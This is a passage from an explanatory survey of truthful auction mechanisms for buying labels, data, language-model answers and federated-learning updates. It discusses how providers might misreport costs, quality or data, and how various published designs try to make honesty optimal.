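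Paying every worker to find out how accurate they are is expensive in a large pool. Jain and colleagues show that, under the quick rule above, the buyer can safely drop some workers early if they are expensive and can't be accurate enough to justify their price. In their simulation of 1,100 workers, 600 charged the highest price and were right only two thirds of the time. Dropping workers early reduced costs sharply after a few tasks, and the chosen groups met the 90 percent target in all 1,200 runs.

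However, the formula behind the quick rule is very conservative. It requires the sum of 2q − 1 over the group to be at least 6 ln(1/α). For 90 percent accuracy, it requires 24 workers who are each right 80 percent of the time, although five would be enough.

Like the single-provider platform, the auction treats accuracy as fixed, but workers can become careless after the learning phase because later grades no longer affect who gets the tasks. To prevent this, the buyer would have to keep grading and be willing to reopen the competition.

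### What has followed the bandit auction

Bhat and colleagues added private capacities to the problem. Their auction learns quality while it buys, and in simulations the buyer's gain approached what it would have been with quality known from the start. In this version, honesty is a provider's best strategy only on average over the other providers' possible costs and capacities.

More recently, in *Contextual Procurement Auctions with Bandit Learning*, Chen, Feng and Zhao (2026) let a provider's value depend on the kind of request, so one model might win the programming questions and another the legal ones. The buyer chooses one provider for each request but may use several over many requests.

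In the first of two designs, the buyer starts with a learning phase, in which it tries out the providers without looking at their bids. It then fixes its estimates of their quality and uses them to choose providers and set payments. Each provider's dominant strategy is to report its costs honestly. With T requests, the total loss from choosing the wrong providers grows roughly as T^(2/3). With four providers, two kinds of request and a million requests in all, the learning phase takes 20,000 requests.

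In the other, the buyer fixes only the estimates that determine payments and keeps learning whom to choose. The learning phase shrinks to about 2,800 requests, and the loss grows only as √T. But a provider's bid now affects what the buyer learns later, so honesty is only approximately optimal. Under a further condition on how close the competing scores are, the average gain from lying shrinks as T^(−1/4). Reducing it to a tenth would take 10,000 times as many requests.

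Chen and colleagues also found gaps in the proof of a similar auction for language models, which Patra, Damle and colleagues published in 2026. That auction does extra testing on providers that still look competitive, judged partly by their bids. The proof doesn't establish that the auction is exactly truthful, though it may still be approximately truthful.

*Error-Aware Reverse Auction Mechanism for Large Language Model Routing* (2026) proposes an auction in which the providers do the estimating. They bid before the buyer assigns a task, and the buyer settles the payment after evaluating the answer. A buyer can use this rule without a long history, as long as it can tell whether each answer met the task's requirements.

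Tasks can also depend on one another, as when one model plans a program and others write and test it. The buyer then has to choose the providers together. *Truthful and Expected-Payment-Optimal Model Routing in Graph-Based Agentic Workflows* (2026) proposes an auction that assigns all the tasks at once and uses virtual costs to keep the expected payment low. Providers report only their cost per unit of work, and the amount of work is public, so the auction removes the gain from overstating costs but doesn't deal with false claims about quality.

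### Buying from thousands of people

Some buyers need data from people who each hold a single record, such as patients. In *Low-Cost Learning via Active Data Procurement* (Abernethy, Chen and colleagues, 2015), these people arrive one at a time, so the buyer doesn't choose a set. The buyer offers each person a price that depends on how much their record would help its current model, and the person accepts if the price covers their cost.

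People with a disease may want more money for their records than healthy people do, which would leave the buyer with too few records from people with the disease. The buyer corrects for this by giving more weight to records it was unlikely to buy. If it had a one-in-four chance of buying a record, it counts that record four times.

With a budget of B, the model's error exceeds the best possible error by an amount of order 1/√B, so quadrupling the budget roughly halves the excess. Abernethy and colleagues assume that people may lie about their costs but can't invent data. They suggest a trusted third party, such as a hospital, could confirm the records.

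### Auctions for federated learning

In federated learning, each provider trains a copy of a shared model on its own phone or server and sends a central platform the updated model but not the data. The platform averages the updates. It usually needs many providers, and it can't inspect the data they trained on.

*Toward an Automated Auction Framework for Wireless Federated Learning Services Market* (Jiao, Wang and colleagues, 2019) presents an auction for this setting. Each provider reports a price, the size of its dataset, and the distance between its mix of labels and that of the whole population. This distance is the sum, over all labels, of the absolute difference between the label's share of the provider's data and its share of the population. If half of all pictures show cats and half show dogs, a provider with 80 percent cats and 20 percent dogs has a distance of 0.3 + 0.3 = 0.6.

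In their experiments, the shared model became more accurate as the total amount of data grew, with diminishing gains, and less accurate as the average distance grew. The best group of providers therefore depends on all of these reports together. Providers may also need the same wireless channels, so some can't take part at the same time. Finding the best group is again NP-hard.

Jiao and colleagues sort providers into groups with similar distances, treat everyone within a group as equally representative, and add providers one by one according to how much each would contribute. A chosen provider would still be chosen if it asked a lower price or offered a larger dataset, and the platform pays it the highest price it could have asked and still been chosen. Another version of their method, which uses a neural network to choose the providers, produced a larger total gain in simulations.

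Neither version checks what providers report about their data. Jiao and colleagues assume that no provider overstates its amount of data or understates its distance, because they would count that as an attack on the system. Without this assumption, the provider with 80 percent cats could claim an even mix, or twice as many pictures, and would look like a better bidder, as A did.

*Knowledge-Free Correlated Agreement for Incentivizing Federated Learning* (2026) concludes that many reward schemes based on providers' own statements about their data, accuracy or costs make it a dominant strategy to report the best possible result and skip the training. Secure hardware could certify the training, but may be impractical on phones and small sensors.

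Other recent designs focus on giving providers a reason to be honest. *Long-Term Client Selection for Federated Learning with Non-IID Data* (2025) ranks providers by a measure of quality per unit of data and bases payments on the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves rule. In *Incentives in Federated Learning with Heterogeneous Agents* (2025), providers report what kinds of cases their data contain. A provider is useful if it has many cases on which two candidate models disagree, because those cases show which model is better. The paper uses an efficiently computable approximation to set contributions and payments that make honest reports optimal, but notes that enforcing the contributions without seeing the data is a separate challenge.

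In *A Bayesian Incentive Mechanism for Poison-Resilient Federated Learning* (2025), the platform tests each provider's update on a small, clean test set that it keeps private. If the error is below a threshold, the platform pays a fixed reward and includes the update in the average. Otherwise it pays nothing and discards the update. Testing an update takes far less computation than training one.

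This check measures the update rather than the data used to produce it. If the current shared model already meets the threshold, a provider can send it back unchanged and collect the reward without training anything. A provider with rare but useful data may fail the check because the small test set contains few cases like those in its data.

The platform could instead pay each provider for its contribution, measured by comparing models trained with different combinations of providers. But *Data Overvaluation Attack and Truthful Data Valuation in Federated Learning* (2025) shows that providers can make their own contribution look larger by misreporting their data during the valuation. To prevent this, the paper sets out a condition for valuations under which a provider can expect the highest value by reporting honestly. That expectation depends on the provider's beliefs about what the others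 will report, so a provider with wrong beliefs might still have gained by lying.
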